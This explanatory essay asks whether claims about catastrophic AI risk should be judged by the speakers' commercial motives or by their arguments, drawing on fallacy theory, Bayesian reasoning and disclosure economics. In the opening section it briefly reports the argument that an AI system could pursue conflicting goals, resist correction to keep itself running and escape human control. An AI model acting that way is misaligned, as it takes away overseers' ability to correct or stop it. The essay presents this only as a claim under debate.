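# Judging AI risk claims by the speaker's motives or by the argument

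## The dispute over motives and the terms it uses

A motive argument is an argument for believing a claim less because the person making it gains if others believe it. People on every side of the dispute over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use such arguments against their opponents. Two have become especially common. Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to attract investment or win favourable rules, while others say the same companies understate it so that they can keep building and selling.

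The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah collected several charges of both kinds in mid-2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, had each announced a preliminary application to list shares on the stock market. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and argued that its hidden goal in seeking regulation was to sideline competitors. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said that both companies' talk of a possible slowdown struck him as "pre-IPO marketing", meaning publicity before the first public sale of shares. In October, Serazio (2026) similarly argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's power. The Stop AI movement, by contrast, dismissed the companies' safety commitments as empty words.

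The charge of understatement starts from the same commercial facts. A company that sells AI models loses money if governments or customers decide that the models are too dangerous to use, so it has a reason to play down the dangers. Anthropic has faced both kinds of complaint at once. According to Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*, a Bulgarian report relaying the American outlet Axios, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of causing panic with his public comments, while critics complained that the authorities had learned late of an intrusion into government websites that involved the company's models. Anthropic denies any deliberate delay and says it informed the White House and the relevant agencies as soon as it finished its internal checks. A complaint about late notice is narrower than a charge of general understatement, but the same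 motive could explain a delay. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* raises both suspicions. It objects that a bill Anthropic supports would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, then adds that many suspect the industry's apocalyptic forecasts of inflating a financial bubble.

Both charges are arguments from motive. Because Anthropic has something to sell, some people infer that the danger is smaller than the company says, and others that it is larger. Both can be true if they concern different dangers. A company might exaggerate a distant catastrophe and play down a fault in its current product. But if they concern the same danger, we can't tell from the company's commercial interest which is right.

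Neither charge is new. In 2023, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent AI researchers, accused companies of profiting from extinction fears, and the accusation returned when company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026. Companies are not the only targets. In the 2023 Schneier on Security essay *AI Risks*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders set out to "decode the motives" of three camps they called doomsayers, reformers and warriors. They found financial motives behind some of the warriors, who speak of national security and competition with China. Among the reformers, whose concerns they shared, the motive they found was personal insight into what algorithmic oppression feels like, which suggests that a motive can also count in a speaker's favor.

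The disputed claim is that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that proponents of this claim think it could happen. The first is through accident or misuse, for instance if AI helps a small group make a biological weapon. The second is that an AI system comes to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Proponents argue that this could happen because designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. The system may then resist correction, since staying in operation and acquiring resources would help it reach whatever goal it has. If such systems also learn to improve themselves, they could become so much more capable than people that people could not regain control. Writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme"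 and "existential" loosely for these outcomes. Here, "catastrophic risk" covers mass death, human extinction and permanent loss of human control.

### The vocabulary

One household example can illustrate most of the terms. A roofer inspects a house and tells the owner that the roof needs replacing before winter.

If the owner thinks "he would say that, he sells roofs" and trusts the diagnosis less, she has made a motive argument. Her argument rests on the roofer's **conflict of interest**, a stake that could distort his judgement or what he reports. He has this conflict whenever his income depends on his own diagnosis, even if he is scrupulous and the roof is rotten, so saying that he has one doesn't accuse him of anything.

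Suppose she goes further and concludes that the roof must be sound because a roofer said it was not. That is the **genetic fallacy**, which treats the origin of a belief as enough to show that the belief is false. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* uses a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is.) Definitions of the genetic fallacy vary slightly. A McGraw Hill textbook glossary defines it as rejecting a claim on the basis of its origin or history. Indiana University's *Arguments X* limits it to calling a claim true or false *solely* because of its origin, which allows that a claim's origin can be relevant. Its example is someone who tells others not to believe a report about tax cuts because of which newspaper printed it. The fallacy can also lead people to accept a claim, as The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out. The owner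 would commit it if she took a neighbour's lack of any stake as proof that the neighbour was right.

Now the roofer explains his reasoning and shows the owner photographs of rotten timber. She doesn't look at them and replies that he earns his living from new roofs. Her reply is a **circumstantial ad hominem**, which cites a speaker's interests or situation instead of answering the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of factory owners who produce studies showing that their pollution is within legal limits. Readers may dismiss the studies as self-serving even though the studies may be sound. The genetic fallacy is a mistaken inference from a claim's origin, whereas the circumstantial ad hominem is a failure to address the reasons offered, so the owner can commit it without drawing any conclusion about her roof.

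**Poisoning the well** happens before the argument is made. Before the roofer arrives, the owner's brother phones and tells her to remember who profits, whatever the roofer reports. By the time she sees the photographs, she can already attribute them to the roofer's motive rather than to the state of her roof. Readers who have learned to regard every safety report from an AI company as marketing will treat the next one the same way, whatever it contains. Some advance warnings are fair, however. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* describes both fallacious and nonfallacious uses of arguments of this family. The brother's call could be nonfallacious if he told her that the firm had billed his neighbour for work it never did, because that is a fact about the firm's record that she can use.

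The last two terms describe what the roofer offers. "I have been up there and the timbers are gone" is **testimony**, a claim the owner can accept only on his word. If he puts up a ladder and invites her to press a screwdriver into the wood, he gives her a **checkable argument**, meaning reasoning or evidence she can examine without relying on his honesty. Most real cases are mixed. The photographs let her judge the rot, but she has to take his word that the roof in them is hers. A company's account of how an unreleased model behaved in its own tests is largely testimony. The reasoning about goals and self-preservation set out above is a checkable argument, because any reader can look for gaps in it, no matter who put it forward.

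### Bulverism

The best-known attack on motive arguments is "Bulverism", a 1940s essay by the writer and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis, collected posthumously in *God in the Dock*. Lewis criticized Freudians, who traced people's opinions to hidden complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to class interest. He asked them whether all thoughts are tainted at the source or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue.

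If all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue too. If a tainted thought can still be true, their opponents' beliefs could be true as well. The remaining option is that only some thoughts are tainted, which Lewis thought every sane person already believed. Checking thoughts against the thinker's wishes will not show which ones are tainted, because some of the things a person would like to believe are bound to be true.

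His example is a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his arithmetic, not to study his psychology. If the arithmetic is right, his wishes are irrelevant. His wishes may help to explain a mistake, but only after somebody has found it in the figures.

Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the reverse procedure, in which one assumes that someone is wrong and then explains why he holds his view. Lewis credited it to an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father correctly say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that "refutation is no necessary part of argument".

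Lewis noticed that both sides of a dispute can question each other's motives. A critic of Christianity can observe that comfortable clergymen had reason to promise poor workers a reward after death, and a Christian can answer that modern people have reason to hope they won't be punished eternally for rejecting Christian morality. Both remarks may be accurate, but the motives would be the same whether Christianity were true or false, so they cannot settle whether it is true. Lewis saw the same stalemate in politics, where capitalists and Communists each dismissed the other side's economics by pointing to its motives.

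The dispute rests on a distinction between the causes of a belief and the reasons for it. Lewis wrote that a Bulverist tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons. But a person can have both. An executive whose fortune depends on AI may also have read the technical literature and drawn a sound conclusion from it, and evidence about his fortune does not show how well he read that literature.

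The bank example assumes that the doubter can see the accounts, and this limit matters a good deal for AI. If the man keeps his books locked away and asks for a loan on his word alone, the lender cannot do the sum, and it becomes sensible to consider the man's need for money. Lewis's rule that one must show a man to be wrong before explaining why he is wrong fits arguments that can be checked, but it helps little with testimony, where the hearer has to decide how far to trust the speaker before anyone has shown whether the claim is true.

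### Four conclusions a motive argument may aim at

People who make motive arguments often leave unsaid what they think follows. There are at least four candidates, and they need different evidence.

| Conclusion | In the roofer's case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | The roof does not need replacing | The state of the timbers |
| The speaker's word is weak evidence | His say-so should move the owner only a little | How often roofers with the same stake condemn sound roofs |
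| The speaker is insincere | He does not believe his own diagnosis | What he tells his colleagues in private; what he does about his own roof |
| The policy the speaker wants would benefit the speaker | He will earn money if she orders a new roof | His price list |

A speaker can easily profit from a claim and still be sincere, or be insincere and still be right. For example, an honest roofer profits from new roofs just as a dishonest one does, and a dishonest roofer may condemn a roof that happens to be rotten.

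Public speakers tend to run together the charges that a speaker benefits from a claim, that the speaker is insincere, and that the claim is false. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng, at the NDTV World Summit 2026 in New Delhi, named three rewards for companies that stoke fear of AI: publicity, money from investors who infer that the technology must be powerful, and regulation that would block freely available rival models. All three are benefits, and Ng's description of the warnings as a tactic also suggests insincerity. He then made a claim of falsity, calling the idea that a company could wipe out humanity ridiculous "because technology just doesn't work that way". He supported this by comparing AI to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safer by finding and fixing one problem after another. Judging whether he is right requires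 examining that comparison, and the three rewards don't help with that.

Replies can be sorted in the same way. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander offers three rebuttals. He writes that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, which bears on whether they are sincere. He adds that experts without company ties are just as worried, which gives the public testimony that does not depend on a company's word. He also says the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", which bears on whether the companies would gain from them. Even if all three rebuttals succeed, a reader still needs a separate account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

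Inconsistent behaviour bears mainly on whether a speaker is sincere. Zeteo finds it damning that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent but still works there. He may not mean it, or he may mean it and think his work lowers the risk. The size of the risk is a separate question. Similarly, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advice to exercise does not become bad advice because the neighbour who gives it never exercises.

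Some arguments that sound like denials of the danger are only about who benefits. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one they call the Distraction Argument. Its premises are that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and legislators to the future. Its conclusion is that such talk distracts from the harms AI does today. They doubt parts of this. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and suggest that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. But even if every premise were true, the danger of extinction could still be real, because the argument as they set it out contains no premise about how likely extinction is.

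Benefit is usually the easiest of the four to establish because share prices and draft laws are public. This may be why critics so often start there and then speak as if they had shown the rest. Showing insincerity also takes evidence of what the speaker privately believes, and showing falsity takes evidence about AI. Showing that the testimony is weak takes less additional evidence. The owner who cannot climb onto her roof is right to give the roofer's fee some weight, and how much depends on what an honest roofer and a dishonest one would each have told her.

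## How far a speaker's interests should lower belief in a claim

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, turns the comparison of the honest and the dishonest roofer into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

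The **likelihood ratio** is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With testimony, the evidence is just the fact that this speaker made this claim. The hearer therefore needs to estimate how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

In this invented example, a hearer thinks a new AI system has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, so her odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Four kinds of speaker might then examine the system and report to her.

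| Speaker | Chance he warns if it is dangerous | Chance he warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Her probability after a warning | Her probability if he does not warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Always warns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | (never happens) |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

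A warning from the speaker with no stake raises her odds to 0.25 × 8, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67. The speaker who profits is slightly more likely than the other to warn about a dangerous system, but he would also warn about most safe ones, so his warning raises her probability only from 0.20 to 0.27.

If she had taken him for a neutral expert and then learned of his stake, she should lower her belief from 0.67 to 0.27. His motive justifies that large drop, but 0.27 is still above the 0.20 she started with. Even the man who always warns leaves her at 0.20, because his warning is no evidence either way. A motive can make testimony worthless as evidence, but the testimony counts against the claim only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

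Such a speaker could be a company that advertises the dangers of a weak model to make it sound powerful and keeps quiet about a dangerous one for fear of a ban. If the company warned about dangerous systems with probability 0.3 and about safe ones with probability 0.6, its warning would lower her probability of danger to 0.11. A critic who infers from a company's warnings that the danger is smaller than people thought needs to show that the company is more likely to warn about safe systems than about dangerous ones, not just that it profits from warning.

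The last column of the table is relevant to the opposite charge, that companies understate danger. What a speaker says is weaker evidence when it serves his interests and stronger evidence when it goes against them. When a speaker who loses by warning stays quiet, the hearer's belief falls only from 0.20 to 0.13, because the speaker would often have stayed quiet anyway. When someone who profits from alarm examines a system and reports nothing, his silence is almost as reassuring as a neutral expert's.

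In practice, it is hard to estimate how often a speaker gives false alarms. The fact that he profits suggests that he gives more than a neutral person would, but not how many more. The best evidence is how often he has warned about things that turned out to be harmless.

It also matters how many speakers there are and where they got their views. If five people with the profiteer's figures each reached a judgement separately, their warnings would multiply to a ratio of about 7.6, nearly as good as one neutral expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how lay people can choose between specialists who disagree, shows when this multiplication fails. His example is a guru with slavish followers. Followers who would agree with the guru whether or not he was right add no evidence, however many of them there are. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is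 more likely to agree when the first is right than when he is wrong. Ten executives repeating one briefing therefore provide about as much evidence as one, and the same is true of ten commentators repeating that the executives are selling something. An engineer who read the briefing, looked for mistakes and still agreed would add more evidence than another executive repeating it.

### Statements against interest

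The warning from the speaker who loses by it is a **statement against interest**, a claim that harms the speaker's interests if others believe it. He warns about dangerous systems only half as often as the neutral expert, but his warning changes the hearer's belief the most because he almost never warns about a safe one. American evidence law rests on a similar idea. Courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what an absent person said, but they admit some statements so damaging to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them.

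Two conditions limit how much weight such a statement deserves. First, the speaker has to lose more by making it than he gains. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof will last another ten years loses a job, but he may expect his apparent honesty to win him work on the whole house next spring. Second, the speaker has to know what he is talking about. A statement against his interest is good evidence that he is sincere, but he can still be mistaken. The figure of 0.02 in the table assumes that he is rarely dishonest and rarely mistaken.

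When an AI company warns of catastrophe, it is often unclear whether the warning goes against its interests. If the warning frightens customers and invites regulation, the last row of the table applies, and on the invented figures the hearer would give the claim a probability of 0.83. If it impresses investors and burdens smaller rivals, the second row applies, and the probability would be 0.27. How much the hearer should believe the warning therefore depends almost entirely on how customers, investors and legislators actually respond, and judging that requires evidence about them.

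The more specific an admission is, the easier it is to tell whether it serves or hurts a company's interests. Admitting that its own product failed a particular test mostly hurts the company itself, whereas saying that "advanced AI could be dangerous" spreads the harm across the whole industry. It is also harder to see what the company gains from the specific admission.

### When the evidence makes the speaker irrelevant

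So far, the speaker has offered only his word. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers speakers who also give their reasons. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener, Arthur, gives the geologist's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the teenager's 10 per cent, and he is right to treat them differently. Then both present full technical arguments, which are equally good and have references that check out. If Arthur can follow the arguments, the geologist now has at best a minor advantage.

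This is called **screening off**, meaning that facts about the speaker add nothing once the evidence is known. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90 per cent of the time when it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should give a 90 per cent chance, and learning that it is night should not change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

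Experts fit the same pattern. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. In symbols:

P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument)

Someone who knows only an expert's conclusion can still learn from the argument for it, because the expert may have misjudged that argument.

A speaker's financial interest can affect what he believes and tells people, but not whether the claim is true. A hearer who has the full argument and can assess it therefore doesn't need to consider the speaker's finances. In Lewis's example of the man with the bank balance, anyone who has checked the man's arithmetic can ignore his hopes.

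Screening off fails in two common situations. In the first, the speaker chooses which evidence the hearer sees. Suppose a company wants to show that a safeguard works, and a reader thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it does. The company runs one test at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so a useless safeguard would pass by luck one time in 20. If a working safeguard would pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass is 16 times as likely from a working safeguard as from a useless one, and it raises the reader's probability to 0.80.

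Now suppose the company ran 20 independent tests and published one that passed. A useless safeguard has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one test, and a working one has a chance of almost 100 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6, and the reader should end with a 0.28 probability that the safeguard works.

A published test may look exactly the same whether or not the company ran others it didn't publish, so even a careful reader can't tell the difference. The company's interest is still relevant because it affects how many other tests there may have been. For example, Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer-drug studies in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with company funding.

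Researchers who want to alarm people can also select their evidence, by trying hundreds of prompts on a model and publishing the one that produced a threat. This doesn't weaken a claim that the model can make threats, because one genuine case proves it. But to judge a claim about how often the model makes them, the reader needs to know the number of attempts.

Screening off also fails when the hearer cannot check the premises. Goldman distinguishes exoteric statements, which a lay person can verify, from esoteric ones, which only specialists can. A lay hearer has to accept esoteric premises on someone's word, so an argument built on them is still partly testimony. Yudkowsky makes the same exception for listeners who cannot follow a technical argument and hear only "impressive noises".

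He accepts two further limits, even for capable listeners. A better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps rest on an intuition that takes decades to develop. He would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, though he reports having found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

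Missing counterevidence has been a problem in the AI debate itself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on how far to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts, argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been highly confident of a "fast take-off", in which AI goes very quickly from modest abilities to abilities far beyond ours, because the published case had significant gaps. When writers later set out arguments for a slower take-off, a number of people became much more sympathetic to that view. A reader in 2005 could have checked every step of the published case and still been overconfident, not because of the speaker's motives but because the counterarguments weren't yet in print.

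### Cheap talk and disclosure

Economists have studied how much a listener can learn from an interested party, and the answer depends heavily on whether that party can lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two usual assumptions as the ends of a continuum. In **cheap talk**, nobody can verify what the speaker says, and lying does not directly harm the speaker. In **verifiable disclosure**, the speaker can withhold information but cannot say anything false. Real statements fall in between. *Cheap talk models* (2025), lecture slides from Duke University, contrasts companies' formal filings about important events, which outsiders can partly verify, with managers' earnings forecasts, which are closer to cheap talk because the law partly shields them from liability.

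*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a claim from an interested speaker can be informative even when nothing backs it but the speaker's word. In the paper's model, the speaker tells the listener only which range the truth lies in, and the listener can believe him.

For example, suppose a system's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and a regulator wants to set the strictness of the rules equal to the danger. Her adviser knows the danger but wants the rules to be 0.1 stricter than she does. If she took his exact figures at face value, he would add 0.1 to each, so she cannot rely on them.

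She can rely on two rough messages, "low" for danger below 0.3 and "high" for danger above it. She sets strictness at the middle of the range she is told, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows the danger is 0.3 wants strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. He prefers the response to "low" if the danger is lower and the response to "high" if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie.

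If the adviser gives the message that suits his bias, the danger could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. If he gives the "low" message, which goes against his bias, the danger is between 0 and 0.3. The "low" range shrinks as his bias grows. At a bias of 0.25 it disappears, and his advice becomes useless.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when speaker and listener want the same thing, and talk conveys nothing useful when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. AI companies and the public fall between these extremes. Both would lose from a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much risk is worth taking and who should pay for precautions. The model suggests that a company's rough statement ("this system needs much more care than the last one") can carry some information even when its exact figures do not.

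The listener can do much better when disclosures are verifiable. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell when he is hiding something, she assumes it is very bad, so his best response is to reveal everything.

Suppose companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is the safest and each score is equally common, and each company chooses whether to publish its score. If none published, buyers would assume each company had the average score, 5.5. Companies with a 6 or higher would then publish to show that they are safer than that. The remaining companies would average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would publish too. That would lower the average to 2, so companies with a 3 would publish, and then those with a 2. Only companies with a 1 would stay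 quiet, so buyers would be right to assume that a silent company has the lowest score.

On this account, a self-interested company can be fully informative if it cannot lie and its audience is suspicious enough. The buyer only needs to know that the company has a score.

But people are often not suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested a simplified version of the game in a laboratory. A sender saw a number and either reported it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, while senders earned more when the guesses were high. Participants played 45 rounds, switching roles at random and playing with a new anonymous partner each time.

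Receivers persistently guessed too high when the sender said nothing, and senders exploited this by withholding low numbers. It helped to show receivers the true number after every round or to tell them how often senders had disclosed each number, but it didn't help to tell them only the average of the disclosed numbers.

There are also good reasons to be less suspicious of silence than Milgrom's buyer, who knows that the salesman has the data. If a seller may never have collected any, silence could mean ignorance, although a company can also avoid running a test so that nobody can demand the result. Jin and colleagues list other explanations from earlier research, including the cost of gathering and publishing information, the fear of lawsuits, and the worry that disclosing a good result today will make silence harder to explain after a bad one. AI companies can also say that a detailed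 account of how a model helped with a weapon or a computer attack could itself be dangerous. That may well be true, but they can say it whether the result was good or bad, which makes their silence harder to interpret.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed her. If a company publishes five impressive test results out of an unknown number, readers can likewise assume that the unpublished results are no better than the worst of the five.

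A listener who cannot make these inferences may do better hearing from two interested parties than from one. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties want may not need them to compete. For an unsophisticated one, competition is generally not enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has reason to reveal what the other hides. An AI company and a group campaigning to shut it down are therefore a more useful pair than two rival AI companies that both want light regulation, because the rivals' interests align on the question of danger.

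### When an attack on the speaker is fair

Philosophers who write about fallacies make much the same distinction between taking someone's word and judging their argument. *Fallacies of relevance*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a defence lawyer who reveals that a witness cheated on her taxes. This is not a fallacy, because the jury has to decide whether to take the witness's word. If the witness had offered an argument instead, her cheating would not matter, because an argument can be judged on its own merits.

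Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. If the novice has evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence against the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice is justified in trusting the other more. Goldman counts sincere bias as well as lying, since an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly may sincerely come to see cases their way. He also notes that whole research communities may exaggerate their findings to attract money, a charge that could apply to almost anyone who works on AI.

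Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present claims can still check some past ones, because a claim that only experts can assess when it is made may later become one that anyone can check. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see.

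Even if a novice cannot follow a debate between two experts, she has some reason to think that one knows more if that expert rebuts every point and the other never answers. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poorer evidence of expertise, because people can be coached in them.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a checklist for citizens with a secondary education and web access. She says they should ask whether a speaker has the relevant expertise, is honest, and answers critics. She lists conflicts of interest first among the reasons to doubt a speaker's honesty, followed by past dishonesty, misleading use of data, and misrepresenting opponents.

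The third question may be the most useful for AI. Anderson's example is a denier of evolution who claims that there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and repeats that there are none. A lay person who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered. Lay people can test AI executives and their critics in the same way. A company fails the test if it keeps repeating a safety claim after outsiders have published a specific objection, and so does a critic who answers every new experiment by repeating that the company wants publicity.

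Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even when the audience recognises that it is irrelevant. Knowing the rules about fallacies may therefore offer little protection. Someone who dislikes technology companies can agree that an executive's wealth is irrelevant to his argument and still think less of the argument.

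### Sorting the case for AI risk

The case for catastrophic risk is a mixture of claims, and a speaker's interests matter much more for some of them than for others.

The public reasoning about goals and control requires the least trust in the speaker, since any reader can check it for gaps. Readers can check Andrew Ng's comparison of AI with aviation in the same way, and its soundness depends on whether engineers will be able to learn from AI failures one at a time.

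Some of the premises about goals are harder to check. Whether training produces systems with stable goals of their own is a technical question that most readers need specialists to answer. These readers still have to trust someone, though it need not be the companies.

Published experiments can supply some of those premises, though accepting them takes a moderate amount of trust. A paper that gives the prompts, the scoring method and the full results lets other researchers look for flaws in the design. If they can also run the same model, they can repeat the work, which makes a false report risky for whoever wrote it. If the company has withdrawn the model or never released it, they can only inspect the reasoning. In either case, it matters how many set-ups the researchers tried before the one they published. Most of the public can't check the work themselves, so it also matters whether anyone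 independent has done so.

Readers have to take unpublished internal evaluations almost entirely on trust. When a company announces that its new model passed its safety tests, they have to accept that the tests took place, that they were hard enough, and that the company did not leave out the failures. The announcement also helps the company sell the model, so readers should believe it much less readily. They should be less skeptical of an announcement that the model failed, if the failure is specific and likely to reduce sales. Outside evaluators with real access can check some of these claims, so that readers no longer have to rely on the company's word for them.

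Personal probability estimates are close to pure testimony as well. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, he is combining his reading, experience and intuition in a way nobody else can retrace. A listener can judge any reasons he gives on their merits, but the number itself adds only as much evidence as his expertise, independence and record can support. The same is true of a critic who puts the chance near zero.

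As in Goldman's eclipse example, forecasters could earn more trust by making predictions that anyone can later check, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year. A good record on such forecasts is some evidence of judgement about AI, but weaker evidence of judgement about extinction, which is a different kind of question. Nobody can build a record of correct extinction forecasts, and if the world survives the decade, that will be roughly what someone who put the risk at 10 per cent expected.

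## When every side can be accused of bias

A reader who has to rely on someone else's judgment about AI will struggle to find anyone without a stake. AI companies have products to sell. A safety researcher's funding and standing depend on people thinking the danger is serious. A professor who has spent thirty years improving machine learning has reason to hope that the work was harmless, and a well-known critic of AI hype would be embarrassed if the hype turned out to be justified.

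Anyone who wants to dismiss one of these speakers can therefore find a real interest to mention. Scott Alexander showed how easy this is by accusing himself in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). A liberal could explain away his opinions by noting that he is a well-off straight white man, and a conservative by noting that he is a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. Accusers can also make up a bias. Someone who says that "anti-tech populism" lies behind the demand for technology regulation may only be restating that some people want regulation.

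People's existing beliefs influence which accusation of bias they make. Alexander describes an experiment in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same deliberately neutral video, and each group thought it favoured the other. Similarly, someone who thinks AI warnings are overblown will notice that a safety institute needs donors but may not notice that a reassuring executive owns shares, while someone who fears AI will tend to do the reverse. Both accusations rest on true facts, but a listener mostly learns from them which side the accuser was already on.

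People can agree that a speaker has a stake and still disagree about whether to discount his arguments. Alexander imagines King Edward and a Jew debating whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has much more to lose, yet it would be perverse to discount his arguments for that reason. But when a tobacco executive and a scientist debate whether cigarettes are dangerous, the executive's stake does seem to count against him. Alexander finds no clear principle that separates the two cases, and suspects that people credit the more affected party with special insight when that party is on their side and with bias when it isn't.

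Separating questions of fact from questions about what to do resolves part of the puzzle. The Jewish person's losses are a reason against the expulsion, whereas the executive's income does not affect what smoke does to lungs. Whether AI could kill everyone is a question of fact, but whether to slow its development depends partly on whose losses matter, so an engineer who would lose her job has a claim to be heard because of her stake.

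### What the cause of a belief can show

Alexander also asks what he should do when someone suggests that he holds an opinion only because he grew up in a liberal Jewish environment. He thinks it over, the opinion still seems right, and he can do nothing more with the suggestion.

The philosopher Roger White takes up this kind of challenge in *You just believe that because* (2010). In his example, he believes his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, because he remembers the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. In Lewis's terms, that memory is both a cause of the belief and a reason for it. Now suppose a student is told, "You only worry about AI because your university had an AI safety club." The club may well be a cause of her worry, but it is not a reason to think AI is dangerous. Should learning this make her worry less?

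Whether a student who came to worry about AI risk through a club should trust that worry less depends on what the club did. If it introduced her to the arguments and she then judged them carefully, the club explains only how she came across them. If it never mentioned the objections, her evidence has a gap, and she should read them. If members who expressed doubts lost their friends, she has reason to think she would have ended up worried however weak the arguments were. She should then be less confident, at least until she has gone over the arguments again away from the club. The same questions apply to a student from a department where everyone laughed at the idea of AI risk.

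### Ballantyne on calling opponents biased

When someone equally informed and capable disagrees with us, we normally have a reason to be less sure of our own view. Showing that she is biased weakens that reason. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls this move debunking and asks how often it is justified. He treats a bias as a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable views on some question, and he accepts that evidence of bias is a reason to trust someone's word less. But he questions how we get that evidence, and he considers four methods.

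One way to argue that an opponent is biased is to start from the assumption that we are right. If she has the same evidence and ability as we do and made no careless mistake, then bias must explain her error. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, however expert, and never change their mind.

Another way to support a charge of bias is to point to evidence so strong that only a biased person could resist it. This works against informed members of the Flat Earth Society, who know about the photographs from space. But the evidence isn't that strong in most disputes people care about.

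We can also identify something that tends to bias people. At a high-school music contest, a man says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and we then learn that he is Aksel's father. Discounting his opinion seems reasonable, because parents overrate their children. It would be less reasonable if he were a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favouritism.

The remaining method is to assume that we are unbiased and conclude that, since bias has led one side into error, it must be the other side. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admitted to reasoning roughly like this about some of his colleagues, and conceded that it risked making him sound like "a bit of a jerk".

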